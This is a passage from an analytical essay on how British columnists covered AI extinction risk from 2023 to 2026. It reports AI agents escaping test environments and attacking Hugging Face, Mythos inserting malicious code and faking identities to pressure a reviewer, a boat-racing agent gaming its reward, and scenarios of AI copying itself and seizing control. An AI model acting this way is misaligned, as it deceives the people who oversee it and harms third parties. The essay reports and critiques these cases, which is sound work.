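Critics also asked who had decided what the summit would discuss. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the digital rights group Open Rights Group organised a letter from more than 100 signatories who wanted communities, workers and civil society to have a voice. Connected by Data's list of press reactions includes an Observer piece headlined "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are" and a Guardian piece whose headline said that Sunak's plan had "no teeth" and that big technology companies would exploit this. Editors usually write headlines,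 so these two are evidence of how the papers presented the subject, not of how the writers reasoned. The list also comes from one of the summit's critics.

The summit's agreement on testing shows why the complaint about companies was reasonable. Eight companies agreed that governments could assess their models before release, but the arrangement was voluntary, and no company had to hold back a model that did badly. People worried about corporate power had reason to object, as did people worried about extinction, who needed a rule that would bind even the most reckless company. The two camps seldom presented this as a shared complaint.

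Verdicts on what the summit achieved depended partly on what writers thought of the prime minister. Chris Smyth, the Times's Whitehall editor, suggested that Sunak had three aims for the summit, only one of which had much to do with AI, according to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* That aim was to push existential risk up the world's agenda, which Smyth thought Sunak had already done. The others were to show that Britain had recovered from the turmoil after Brexit and to make Sunak look like a leader for the future.

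Columnists had the most fun with Sunak's 40-minute interview of Musk on the final evening. In the Times, Matt Chorley wondered why the prime minister was "sitting here like Gloria Hunniford", the veteran chat-show host, and hanging on the words of a man who had driven Twitter towards the ground. The joke about Sunak's dignity is fair. When Musk raised a version of the shutdown problem, saying that humanoid robots would need a physical off-switch in case a software update one day made them less friendly, Sunak replied, "You're not selling this."

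Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that all this mockery had hidden real progress. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he wrote that the British state's reputation had sunk so low that any ministerial announcement attracted a torrent of cynicism. The Independent's columnist similarly wrote that in normal times the press would have said the prime minister had had a good week. The most concrete success was that China and the United States had shared a stage and signed the same statement on AI risk, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called "a major achievement in itself". That is a good reason to think the summit was worth holding, though it leaves open whether the signatories would do anything that cost them money.

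### Malik on the people who control AI

Two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board sacked Sam Altman, and within five days he was back. In his Observer column of 26 November, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, Malik (2023) took the episode as a sign of a contradiction in the company. Musk, Peter Thiel and other rich founders had set OpenAI up in 2015 as a charity that would build AGI for the good of humanity, while warning that AI might be a terrible threat. In 2019 the charity created a profit-making subsidiary, which eventually raised more than $11bn from Microsoft. Malik wrote that dread of AI "seems to have driven" the attempt to remove Altman. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so Malik was guessing, but his argument doesn't depend on the guess.

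That argument has four premises:

1. Chatbots are superb at predicting the next word but do not grasp what words mean, so AGI is a long way off and people exaggerate the danger from it.
2. Aligning AI with "human values" presupposes that people share a set of values, and they do not.
3. Where AI does absorb human values, the result is often unjust, because it learns from the records of a society that discriminates.
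4. Tools rarely cause harm by themselves. People cause it by using them, especially people who already have power.

Malik concluded that any discussion of AI should start with the people who exploit it. He added that powerful people have an interest in portraying current social problems as future technological ones.

The first premise, which Malik had also used in his June column, has held up worst. He now supported it with a remark by Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, that AGI would not arrive even "in the lifetime of your children's children". Much of the column does not depend on this premise, though, because a company that owned a working AGI would have far more power than any he was describing.

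His second premise is the most original, and much of it is right. He pointed to Britain's new Online Safety Act, which some people welcomed as protection from hatred and others feared as a threat to free speech and privacy. An AI company that promises to align its chatbot with human values has to take sides in such disputes without having been elected to do so.

But the phrase Malik quoted, "aligned with human values and follows human intent", describes two parts of alignment, and his objection applies to the first. The developers of the boat-racing agent did not disagree about values, yet the boat still went round in circles. People who fear extinction mostly worry about this second kind of failure, in which a system does something nobody wants. They can also answer that extinction threatens values nearly everyone shares, since a free-speech campaigner and a supporter of the Online Safety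 Act both want their children to stay alive.

Even so, Malik's question would become more urgent if engineers solved the technical problem. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would remove one route to extinction but give its owner enormous power over everyone else. If that power were permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

Malik's example for his third premise gives some support to the people he was criticising. He wrote that algorithms discriminate "precisely because they are aligned to human values", meaning the prejudices in the data. But an employer who buys a recruitment tool to find good staff has not asked for one that has learned to copy past managers' prejudices. Such a tool is misaligned for much the same reason as the boat, because it picked up a goal from its training that its makers never chose.

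Malik and Phillips disagreed mainly about the fourth premise. Malik assumed that AI would remain a tool that people use. Phillips had already described researchers who did not know how to control what they were making. If the researchers were right, a more powerful version would be dangerous even if an elected government owned it instead of a greedy company. Malik could reply that they were flattering themselves, and Phillips gave no names or examples to support his most alarming claim. Neither columnist had good evidence about systems that did not yet exist.

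The quarrel at OpenAI supports both of them. Earlier that month VentureBeat had reported that the company's six-member board would decide when it had attained AGI, according to Connected by Data. By the end of November only one of the six was still on the board. This fits Malik's argument, because a handful of people were fighting over a decision that affects everyone and the public had no part in it. For someone who fears extinction, the quarrel tested a safety mechanism. The founders had given a charity the power to overrule the profit motive, and its board lost the first time it made serious use of that power.

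### Wells, Egbert and the fear of democracy

Malik (2024) returned to the subject the following spring in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, published in the Observer on 10 March. The column begins with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagines atomic weapons small enough to carry in a handbag, a global war fought with them, and an unelected world government that brings peace. "The governed will show their consent by silence," says the English king, Egbert. Malik argued that Wells feared both the bomb and the ordinary voter, whom he considered "a violent fool in social and public affairs", and that the novel's solution to the bomb was to take power away from voters.

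He saw the same move at OpenAI. When the company released ChatGPT in 2022, it kept the model's inner workings hidden. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, defended this by saying that people with bad intentions might otherwise use the technology to do great harm. By March 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before the public good, and the company responded by publishing old emails. In one, Sutskever told Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

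Malik argued, roughly, that anyone who says a technology is too dangerous for the public is also claiming a right to run it without the public's interference. He said OpenAI's founders made that claim in private while advertising their openness. He considered the danger they cited imaginary, since the models of the time were "not about to extinguish humanity", and concluded that fear of AI helps its developers avoid scrutiny. He named this trick the "Egbert manoeuvre" and called it menacing.

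His opening example is awkward for his argument, because Wells correctly predicted atomic weapons about 30 years before anyone built one. Wells's contempt for voters was unpleasant and his world government was a dictatorship, but a reader who dismissed the weapons because of the politics would have made a serious mistake. Similarly, extinction from AI may be a real possibility even if tech executives use fear of it to escape scrutiny.

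The emails are also weaker evidence than Malik suggested. He took them to show that the founders had agreed from the beginning that OpenAI could not really be open. But at that time the company had no profitable product or Microsoft investment to protect, so the founders may have sincerely believed what they told each other in private, that they would have to become more secretive as AI advanced. Malik's argument doesn't strictly require them to have been cynical, however. Secrecy that starts from sincere fear keeps out regulators and journalists just as well as cynical secrecy does, and a company has a further reason to maintain it once secrecy is also profitable.

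Whether the charge of Egbertism applies to people outside the companies depends on what they propose. Hogarth wanted legislators to question laboratory heads under oath, which is close to the opposite of consent by silence. But his Island, where selected experts would build God-like AI in secret while the law forbade everyone else to try, would fit in Wells's novel. Malik's criticism is a good one there, even for a reader who shares Hogarth's fears. A total ban on superintelligence is harder for Malik to dismiss, because it would apply to the select few as well and so give no one a monopoly, although some authority would have to enforce it. A former defence secretary later called for such a ban in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, and compared superintelligence to nuclear war.

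The British public also seems to have worried about AI without an elite to frighten it. Connected by Data's round-up of polling from the summit includes a survey for the AI Safety Communications Centre in which 83% of people wanted companies to prove AI systems safe before releasing them. Judging by its name, the centre probably favoured that answer, and most people will say yes to safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. Still, if that figure is roughly right, a democratic government could have put strict controls on AI companies by following public opinion.

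### The same suspicion on the left and the right

John Naughton, a technology columnist for the Observer, had been warning about tech companies' story of AI well before the panic of 2023. In *Media credulity and AI hype*, he summarised that story as one of odd glitches on the way to a glorious future. Later, in *Machine-learning systems are problematic. That's why tech bosses call them 'AI'*, he drew on George Orwell's essay on political language to argue that companies gave an opaque and error-prone technique a romantic name to distract people from its faults.

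Naughton and Malik both suspected companies of distracting the public, but Naughton thought they did so by promising a glorious future, while Malik thought they did so by predicting a terrible one. Both could be right, since the industry makes both claims, sometimes in the same interview. But a theory that explains the optimism and the pessimism equally well is hard to disprove. It also can't help readers decide which of the two is justified, because that depends on the AI systems themselves.

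Orlowski shared Malik's low opinion of them. He wrote that Stanford research had found GPT-4 wrong in 59% of clinical cases, with potentially lethal advice in 7%. He meant this as proof that AI was overrated. In 2023 it was fair evidence against replacing doctors, but it is poor evidence that AI is safe. A system that sometimes gives lethal advice becomes more dangerous as people trust it with more, and the error rate of a 2023 model is a bad guide to later models.

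The two columnists disagreed about the elites more than their similar vocabulary suggests. Malik saw them as calculating people who gained from the fear, whether or not they felt it. Orlowski saw politicians as dupes who had let a fringe movement fill their heads with stories while potholes spread and hospital waiting lists grew. He blamed about $500m from wealthy effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its money, for turning a hobby into a policy. He also made a shrewd observation that Malik missed. The enthusiasts who expected AI to cure everything and the pessimists who expected it to kill everyone were both certain that AGI was coming and differed only on how likely it was to go wrong, so a columnist who attacked only the pessimists would leave that shared assumption unchallenged.

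### Extinction slips down the agenda

Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI faded after the summit. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that people began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and "collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world". This is the impression of a Canadian centre that did not count British columns, but it fits the British columns that are available. Malik's column of March 2024 is the clearest example in the five papers of a regular writer still discussing extinction that year, and he did so to argue that readers should worry about something else.

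The argument had largely moved to the subjects he considered better worries: biased algorithms, mass surveillance, disinformation, censorship and the theft of copyright work. By about May 2024 The Week, a digest of the press, was running pieces on whether the AI bubble was deflating and on Google's decision to put AI answers at the top of its search results. Many of these subjects gave a weekly columnist fresh events to write about, such as a lawsuit or a faked video, whereas the argument that AI could cause human extinction was much the same in March 2024 as it had been in April 2023.

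The apparent lack of columns worrying about extinction may be partly due to paywalls. A columnist at the Times, the Telegraph or the FT could have kept writing about the risk every month without leaving much trace on the open web. The record therefore leans towards the scepticism in the Guardian and the Observer, which was about corporate power.

The Spectator, also outside the five papers, did publish one alarmed piece, by Sean Thomas, in 2024. He listed experts' estimates of the chance of doom and called them "deeply scary". The lowest came from Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought doom less likely than an asteroid strike, and the highest from Eliezer Yudkowsky, at more than 99%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI, put the chance at 70%, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, put it between 10% and 90%.

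These estimates need careful reading. By giving a range of 10% to 90%, Leike came close to admitting that he did not know. The list also gave 30% as the average among 44 AI safety researchers in 2021, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose that career, and a few very high answers can raise the average of such a small group. LeCun worked for a company that was spending heavily on AI. None of the people on the list had a method that would let an outsider check the figure. A newspaper reader could reasonably conclude from the list that informed people disagreed enormously, and that several of those with the highest estimates had worked inside the companies or studied them closely.

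## How extinction returned to the opinion pages, January 2025 to August 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters on the Spectator's list, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It is a story, with dates, about an invented American company that gets AI to do its research and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing China and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down in time and people stay in control, but a very small group holds enormous power. A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere, so it is poor evidence about dates, but it showed readers how AI self-improvement might go from month to month.

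In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a small Californian research institute that Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title summarises their argument, and "it" refers to superintelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company would not sell it to the public.

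British columnists were slow to respond. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced Soares as the man who "didn't move on" when everyone else had. More columns appeared the next month, but two of the best-known writers, Emma Brockes in the Guardian and Martin Wolf in the FT, mentioned neither the scenario nor the book. Brockes was responding to a magazine article that had alarmed her, and Wolf mostly to Mythos, a historian's paper on the AI race and Anthropic's statements.

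### Reviewing a book about the end of the world

The reviewer in UnHerd, a British online magazine outside the five papers, thought Yudkowsky and Soares argued "compellingly" (*What the tech giants aren't telling us*, 2025). In the reviewer's summary, companies that carry on unchecked may soon have a machine that is far cleverer than people, can act in the physical world and has "weird, alien goals". It would have no particular reason to keep oxygen in the air or the planet's surface below the boiling point of water. An old line of Yudkowsky's is that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but could use their atoms for something else.

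This explains how losing control could lead to extinction. The machine doesn't have to target anyone, because people die when it changes the environment for its own purposes, much as builders drain a pond. It still has to be able to work on that scale without anyone stopping it, and the reviewer accepted this too quickly. The reviewer called it "silly" to think people could just switch such systems off, since software can now spend money and money buys goods and services. That is a reason to think an AI could act in the world, but whether it could beat everyone who tried to stop it is a much harder question. The reviewer also described the two as outliers even among people who fear AI, and the summary uses "may" and "unlikely" where the book's title is unqualified.

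David Shariatmadari reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Guardian. Yudkowsky has been predicting doom for about two decades and it has not happened, so any reviewer has to decide how much to hold his record against him. It should count for something, but not much, because he could still be right and no forecaster can build up a record of correct predictions of human extinction. He and Soares expect the disaster to come from superintelligence, which nobody has built. Years of increasingly capable and mostly harmless chatbots are therefore little evidence for or against their claim, though they are evidence against anyone who expected those chatbots to kill people.

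### Lovely against inevitability

Two months before the book came out, the Guardian published the most detailed argument of the period about whether AGI development could be stopped. *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) was a guest essay of 21 July by the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely. He took the risk of extinction seriously but discussed it only briefly. Humans wiped out many other species without meaning to, he wrote, and a true AGI might regard people the way the builders of a hydroelectric dam regard an anthill. He spent the rest of the essay on the most common reply, that AGI is coming whatever anyone does.

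Lovely listed case after case in which people had held back from something useful or profitable. Biologists banned experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then allowed them under rules. Governments abandoned most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes. The Montreal Protocol got rid of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even the atomic bomb was less inevitable than it looks, because the Americans built it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. That changes the lesson of William Hague's comparison of AI with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, since the letter helped to start a race in which Germany was hardly competing.

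Freedland had used a similar list in 2023, but its weakness was that nobody stood to make much money from cloning people. Lovely had a better example in fossil fuels, which are hugely profitable to burn. Even so, an American campaign helped to close more than a third of the country's coal plants in its first five years. He argued that AGI should be easier to restrain, because 82% of the world's energy comes from fossil fuels and nothing yet depends on AGI. That 82% also shows how limited the success has been, but Lovely didn't need a complete halt. He thought it mattered a great deal whether AGI arrived in five years, 20 or 100, and climate campaigners have managed to slow the burning of fossil fuels.

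Lovely proposed regulating computing power. Training the most advanced models takes enormous arrays of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, so governments could order cloud providers to halt any large training run that broke the rules. A threshold of $100m per run would exempt small firms. But Lovely also noted that the computing power to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had existed for more than a decade before anyone used it that way. He meant that progress depends on what people choose to try, but the example also weakens his case for regulation, because it shows that a good idea can turn old, cheap hardware into something new. A limit set in dollars would therefore let through more dangerous models every year unless governments kept lowering it.

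Lovely was stronger on motives. He argued that commercial pressure keeps laboratories from accepting what he called a "safety tax", the delay that testing adds to their products. He quoted Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Governments don't face commercial pressure, but they do compete with each other, and Lovely said little about this except that rival states have made treaties before. He also asked why people who believe AGI is inevitable work so hard to persuade everyone else. His answer was that they would lose the argument if they had to defend AGI on its merits.

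### Brockes and the harmless chatbot

By her own account, the Guardian columnist Emma Brockes had given AI no more than "two seconds' thought" until April 2026. She worried about her household income and about the jobs her children would find in ten years. In her column of 8 April, which survives on QOSHE as *It's finally happened*, she writes that a long New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz changed her mind.

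Brockes began by comparing AI to climate change. Since the 1970s people had worried about inflation and the latest geopolitical crisis when they should have been worrying about a warming planet, and she thought they might be making the same mistake with AI. The comparison is fair as a point about attention but weaker as one about risk, because climate scientists had measurements of carbon dioxide and a well-understood mechanism, while nobody can measure the danger of superintelligence in a comparable way. Brockes relied instead on the New Yorker article and on Altman, who wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. She noticed that he had stopped talking like this once OpenAI became mainly a business, and now promised that "we'll all get better stuff".

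Brockes described the alignment problem as one in which an AI tricks its engineers into thinking it is obeying them, copies itself to secret servers and perhaps seizes the nuclear arsenal. That is the worst that could follow from the problem, which is that an AI may pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It also occurs in mundane cases, such as when an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

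Brockes's most original observation came from talking to ChatGPT, which she doesn't normally use. She asked it to summarise the article about its maker, and it called Altman "a highly influential but controversial figure". She called him a corporate grifter one would hesitate to put in charge of a branch of Ryman, the stationery chain. When she told the chatbot she was afraid of ending up in a permanent underclass, it offered mild reassurance. She found this sweet, witless and apparently unthreatening, which worried her. She argued that voters can't picture the danger because people judge AI by the bland assistant on their phones, which bears no resemblance to what an army or a rogue actor might do with it.

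Brockes was frightened in 2026 by how inoffensive a chatbot was, whereas Freedland had been frightened in 2023 by a transcript in which Microsoft's chatbot threatened its user. Companies train chatbots to talk pleasantly, so a chatbot's manner mostly reflects how well that training worked. Brockes saw this more clearly than Freedland had, and her point also holds for readers who think extinction is far-fetched but worry about surveillance or weapons.

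### Mythos and the front pages

Anthropic announced Mythos, a general-purpose model, the day before Brockes's column appeared. According to John Naughton's Observer column, excerpted in *Wednesday 29 April, 2026* (2026) on his blog, Memex, the model turned out to be world-class at hacking. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected large organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and warned that other developers would soon have similar capabilities and might be less careful with them.

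The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman complained in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that the announcement "didn't even make the front page of a single major news site". He added that the Guardian had preferred a Vogue cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep.

His claim goes further than the contemporary evidence for it. The Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that day that the release did not appear "near the top of the homepage" of any major news site. A story can be on a homepage without being near the top, and homepages change through the day. Bregman may have repeated Hashim's remark without the qualification.

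Tomorrow's Papers' *Newspaper Round Up* (2026) records that the print editions of the Times, the Guardian and the Daily Mail all led on Donald Trump's ultimatum to Iran on 8 April. The Chartered Institute of Journalists' *Journalism History for Wednesday 8th April 2026* (2026) reports that the Telegraph led on a last-minute truce. So Bregman was right that Mythos was nobody's main story, but the comparison with the Vogue cover is unfair. The White House had just had to deny that it planned to use nuclear weapons, and an editor who led on that was not neglecting catastrophic risk.

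The papers soon wrote about Mythos too. Besides Naughton's column and the one in the FT, the Guardian published an editorial, which the University of Michigan's *In the News* lists under the headline "when AI finds every flaw, who controls the internet?" Naughton also treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem. A week earlier he had written about a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. He took these attacks as the first signs of an anti-AI populism driven by economic desperation and distrust of tech elites. Although Mythos was the most alarming model of the spring, extinction was not the main subject of the columns about it or of Naughton's column on the unrest.

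Bregman's broader argument was that the left now denies the danger of AI as the right once denied climate change. He said that sceptics kept changing their objection, claiming first that chatbots only imitate, then that no serious business uses them, and then that it is all a bubble. This reasonably describes what happened to arguments like Malik's, which relied on AGI being generations away. Bregman himself emphasised the dangers of engineered disease, hacking and a few owners who no longer need anyone else's labour or taxes, the last of which had worried Malik all along. Bregman also rejected a moratorium, because he thought developers would move from California to Texas and then to Abu Dhabi. Lovely had given the best answer to this a year earlier, arguing that a ban in one place moves the data centres, but a limit on chips, which come from a handful of suppliers, would apply wherever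 the data centres went.

### The Financial Times expects to fail

The FT columnist who quoted Hashim didn't think anyone would impose such a limit, writing in mid-April, "We won't regulate AI for safety's sake." Governments took decades to act after an American scientist showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and after British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer. Voters meet AI as consumers and struggle to think about what it will do to society. In the previous month, Altman had attracted a third as many Google searches as Mohamed Salah, a 33-year-old footballer who no longer played regularly for Liverpool.

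The history is accurate but leaves out every case on Lovely's list. Cigarettes and carbon kill slowly enough that late regulation still helps. If the people who fear extinction are right, late regulation of AI would be useless, which makes the columnist's prediction more frightening than the column's tone suggests. The columnist compared the situation to travelling at 300 miles an hour in a driverless car without seatbelts, and concluded that "we'll see what happens".

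Martin Wolf, who was nearly as gloomy about the outcome, returned to AI in a run of columns that ended in June 2026. He wrote that AI is "definitely dangerous", that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. The second column is available as the Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) and the third as the Financial Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution*. Neither copy has a byline, but the Portuguese translations, *Mundo precisa regulamentar IA* and *Administrar a revolução da IA*, name Wolf.

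Much of the second column is about accountability. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had announced a "non-human corporation", and Wolf asked who would go to prison when a company with no people in it broke the law, or who would answer for the war crimes of a robot army. He then discussed attacks on computer systems, with Mythos as his example, and lethal pathogens. He never said that AI might kill everyone. He came closest in the third column, where he wrote that civilisation "might not survive the existential shocks and economic disruptions that AI threatens". That sentence covers everything from superintelligence to mass unemployment, and most of what follows is about jobs, liability and the concentration of wealth.

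Wolf drew on the historian Niall Ferguson to explain why regulation would be so hard. Ferguson (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, both constrained only by money and physical limits. Wolf reported Ferguson's view that the second race largely explains why Washington leaves the first alone. This is a problem for the idea that a government could stop its laboratories racing by fining them. A big enough penalty would change each laboratory's choice, but it would also slow the country down against its rival, so the government has the same reason to avoid imposing it as the laboratories have to keep racing. Wolf therefore proposed an AI disarmament treaty between the two powers, which would have to come before strict domestic rules or at least arrive with them.

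Wolf had changed his position on testing, or at least his argument. In May 2023 he had contrasted AI with medicines, which regulators can test because a drug has a known purpose. In June 2026 he wrote that nobody lets drug companies release untested medicines and that "something similar should apply to new AI software". He didn't address his earlier objection. A decent answer to it is that regulators can test a model for particular abilities, such as hacking or designing a virus, without predicting everything it will do to the world. But testing before release doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous while its makers are still using it in private, and Wolf had just quoted Anthropic as saying that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

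Including his 2023 column, Wolf has written at least three columns that deal at length with the dangers of AI, in two separate calendar years. He is the strongest candidate so far for a British columnist with AI catastrophe as a recurring theme, though a strict reader might not count columns that give so much space to jobs. The Times and the Telegraph may have had other candidates in these months, behind their paywalls.

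### Garton Ash in Silicon Valley

Timothy Garton Ash is a historian of modern Europe, a field further from AI than Wolf's. He spent part of the summer of 2026 in California, where a friend at Stanford greeted him with "Welcome to the foothills of the singularity". Garton Ash (2026) reported in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, published on his Substack on 23 August, that the experts there expected an extraordinary takeoff within a couple of years.

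An edited version appeared within three days in a newspaper, almost certainly the Guardian. An aggregator lists *Would even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima be enough* with the writer's name after a vertical bar, which is how the Guardian labels opinion pieces. The extract in Memex's *Wednesday 26 August, 2026* (2026) also follows Guardian style by writing "thinktank" as one word and "pope" in lower case, while Garton Ash's own version does not.

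The takeoff he described depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains each new AI model. This may not be close, even if AI writes more than 90% of the code in leading laboratories, as Bregman said. If coding takes up half of research time and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the other 55% of the work still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of all the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and computers would have to run the experiments fast enough. The takeoff therefore depends on whether AI can take over the work that people still do. Garton Ash reported his hosts' confidence about this without asking what it was based on, but he allowed that they might all be wrong, in which case he expected American financial markets to crash.

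Garton Ash quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance of human extinction at 50% while admitting that he had no idea how to work out the true figure. Garton Ash sensibly declined to offer his own figure for extinction, but he put the probability of some disaster at over 90%. That is easy to accept, because he set no date or minimum size for the disaster, and his example was an attack on critical infrastructure that a former head of America's cybersecurity agency expected within six months. Such an attack could be terrible without making extinction any more likely. A hasty reader may still think that Garton Ash's figure supports Hinton's.

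Garton Ash's best evidence was how AI systems had already behaved. That summer, agents from three companies had broken out of their test environments, and in one case OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos online, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the human reviewer into approving it. Naughton had treated Mythos as a weapon people might misuse. The institute's test suggests that the model could also cheat without being told to, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. As Garton Ash noted, the agents did all this to achieve goals people had assigned them.

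He also asked two chatbots about the case, which was less useful. ChatGPT confirmed that OpenAI's agents had called themselves a "swarm". Claude said it would resist blaming the agents, and he summed up its answer as "Blame it on the humans who trained them!" Claude may be right, but a chatbot has no insight into the agents' conduct beyond the published reports.

### What Hiroshima can and cannot explain

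A paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that it would take a major crisis to make countries govern AI together. Garton Ash thought even this was too optimistic. He feared that a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would not be enough, because the companies would still be competing for profit and the United States and China for power. More than a thousand people working at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. He thought the signatories were obviously right but doubted that anyone would manage a slowdown.

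The history of the bomb mostly supports him. After Hiroshima the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and had its own bomb by 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

The destruction may have helped in another way. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, an earlier forum post, observed that both sides began the Cold War with a concrete example of what the weapons did to a city, and raised the possibility that something similar might avert an AI apocalypse. The example plausibly made leaders more reluctant to use the bomb, but it did not make them reluctant to build it. For anyone who fears superintelligence, building it is the dangerous part, because a government could not count on containing it the way it can keep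 a warhead in a silo for 50 years.

Garton Ash also pointed out that a handful of states kept tight control of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI. Naughton had made the same point on his blog in April. Private development could also make AI easier to control, since governments have more power over a company than over a hostile state, if they choose to use it.

Hiroshima was also a deliberate act, and everyone knew within hours who had done it and with what. The cause of an AI disaster might be much harder to establish. If a power grid failed, the company could blame hackers, the hackers' government could deny everything, and experts could argue for years about whether the model had acted on its own. The harm might also come gradually, with no single event to prompt governments to change course. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International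 Security and Cooperation, compares the threat to nuclear winter, the slow aftermath, and warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race.

Lovely's cases suggest that people may not need a disaster before they act. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research because of risks that were still hypothetical, and countries agreed to protect the ozone layer without waiting for mass deaths. Garton Ash is pessimistic partly because he chose the nuclear bomb as his example, and it is one of the hardest technologies anyone has tried to control.

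The comparison is least useful for thinking about extinction itself. Hiroshima could serve as a warning because nearly all of humanity survived it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a system able to kill everyone would have no reason to destroy one city first and give people time to react. An AI Hiroshima is more likely to come from a weaker system, or from people misusing one. Governments might well respond by guarding against that kind of disaster while the laboratories kept trying to build superintelligence.

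## The wave of columns in autumn 2026

The Spectator, a magazine outside the five papers, ran an alarmed article, *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), four days before the resignation that set off most of the autumn's columns. The article compared the mood in London to that of February 2020, when life was ordinary and a disaster was on its way. It opened with a Russian drone that had hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July, killing three civilians. People had sent the drone there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The writer complained that the strike got a few paragraphs on a weekend when the media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans.

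A weapon that picks its own target is frightening, and newspapers probably should have given it more coverage than hosepipes. But this one did roughly what the people who launched it wanted, so it is poor evidence that AI will escape human control, which columnists were soon arguing about.

### Six days in September

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anxiety about AI reached a record high after the news came out, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary in the American magazine Fortune.

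On 7 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill, which would have the government prohibit the development of superintelligent systems. According to UnHerd (2026), the group argued that the heads of AI companies themselves "put the chance it ends all human life between 10-25%". Bills from individual MPs seldom become law, and this one might have drawn little attention in another week.

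Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He posted on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the "end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

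Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic as head of its Alignment Science team, then backed him in public. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger's post on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

The two men gave different timeframes. Coxon said "end of the decade", which was about four years away, and gave no probability, while Hubinger's 10% estimate covered ten years. Anyone who wrote that insiders saw a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date.

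Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Forlini thought Coxon's warning spread further because the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example, and because they were already worried about jobs and data centres. Hubinger's reply must have helped too, because a company can't so easily dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled when the head of its own alignment research agrees with him.

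On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that spending more on safety was not enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Mike Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all agreed in their own posts.

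Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, common safety standards for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He did not ask anyone to stop, and wrote, "Progress will still seem fast." Sobel's bill would forbid building superintelligence, whereas Amodei wanted to build it more carefully.

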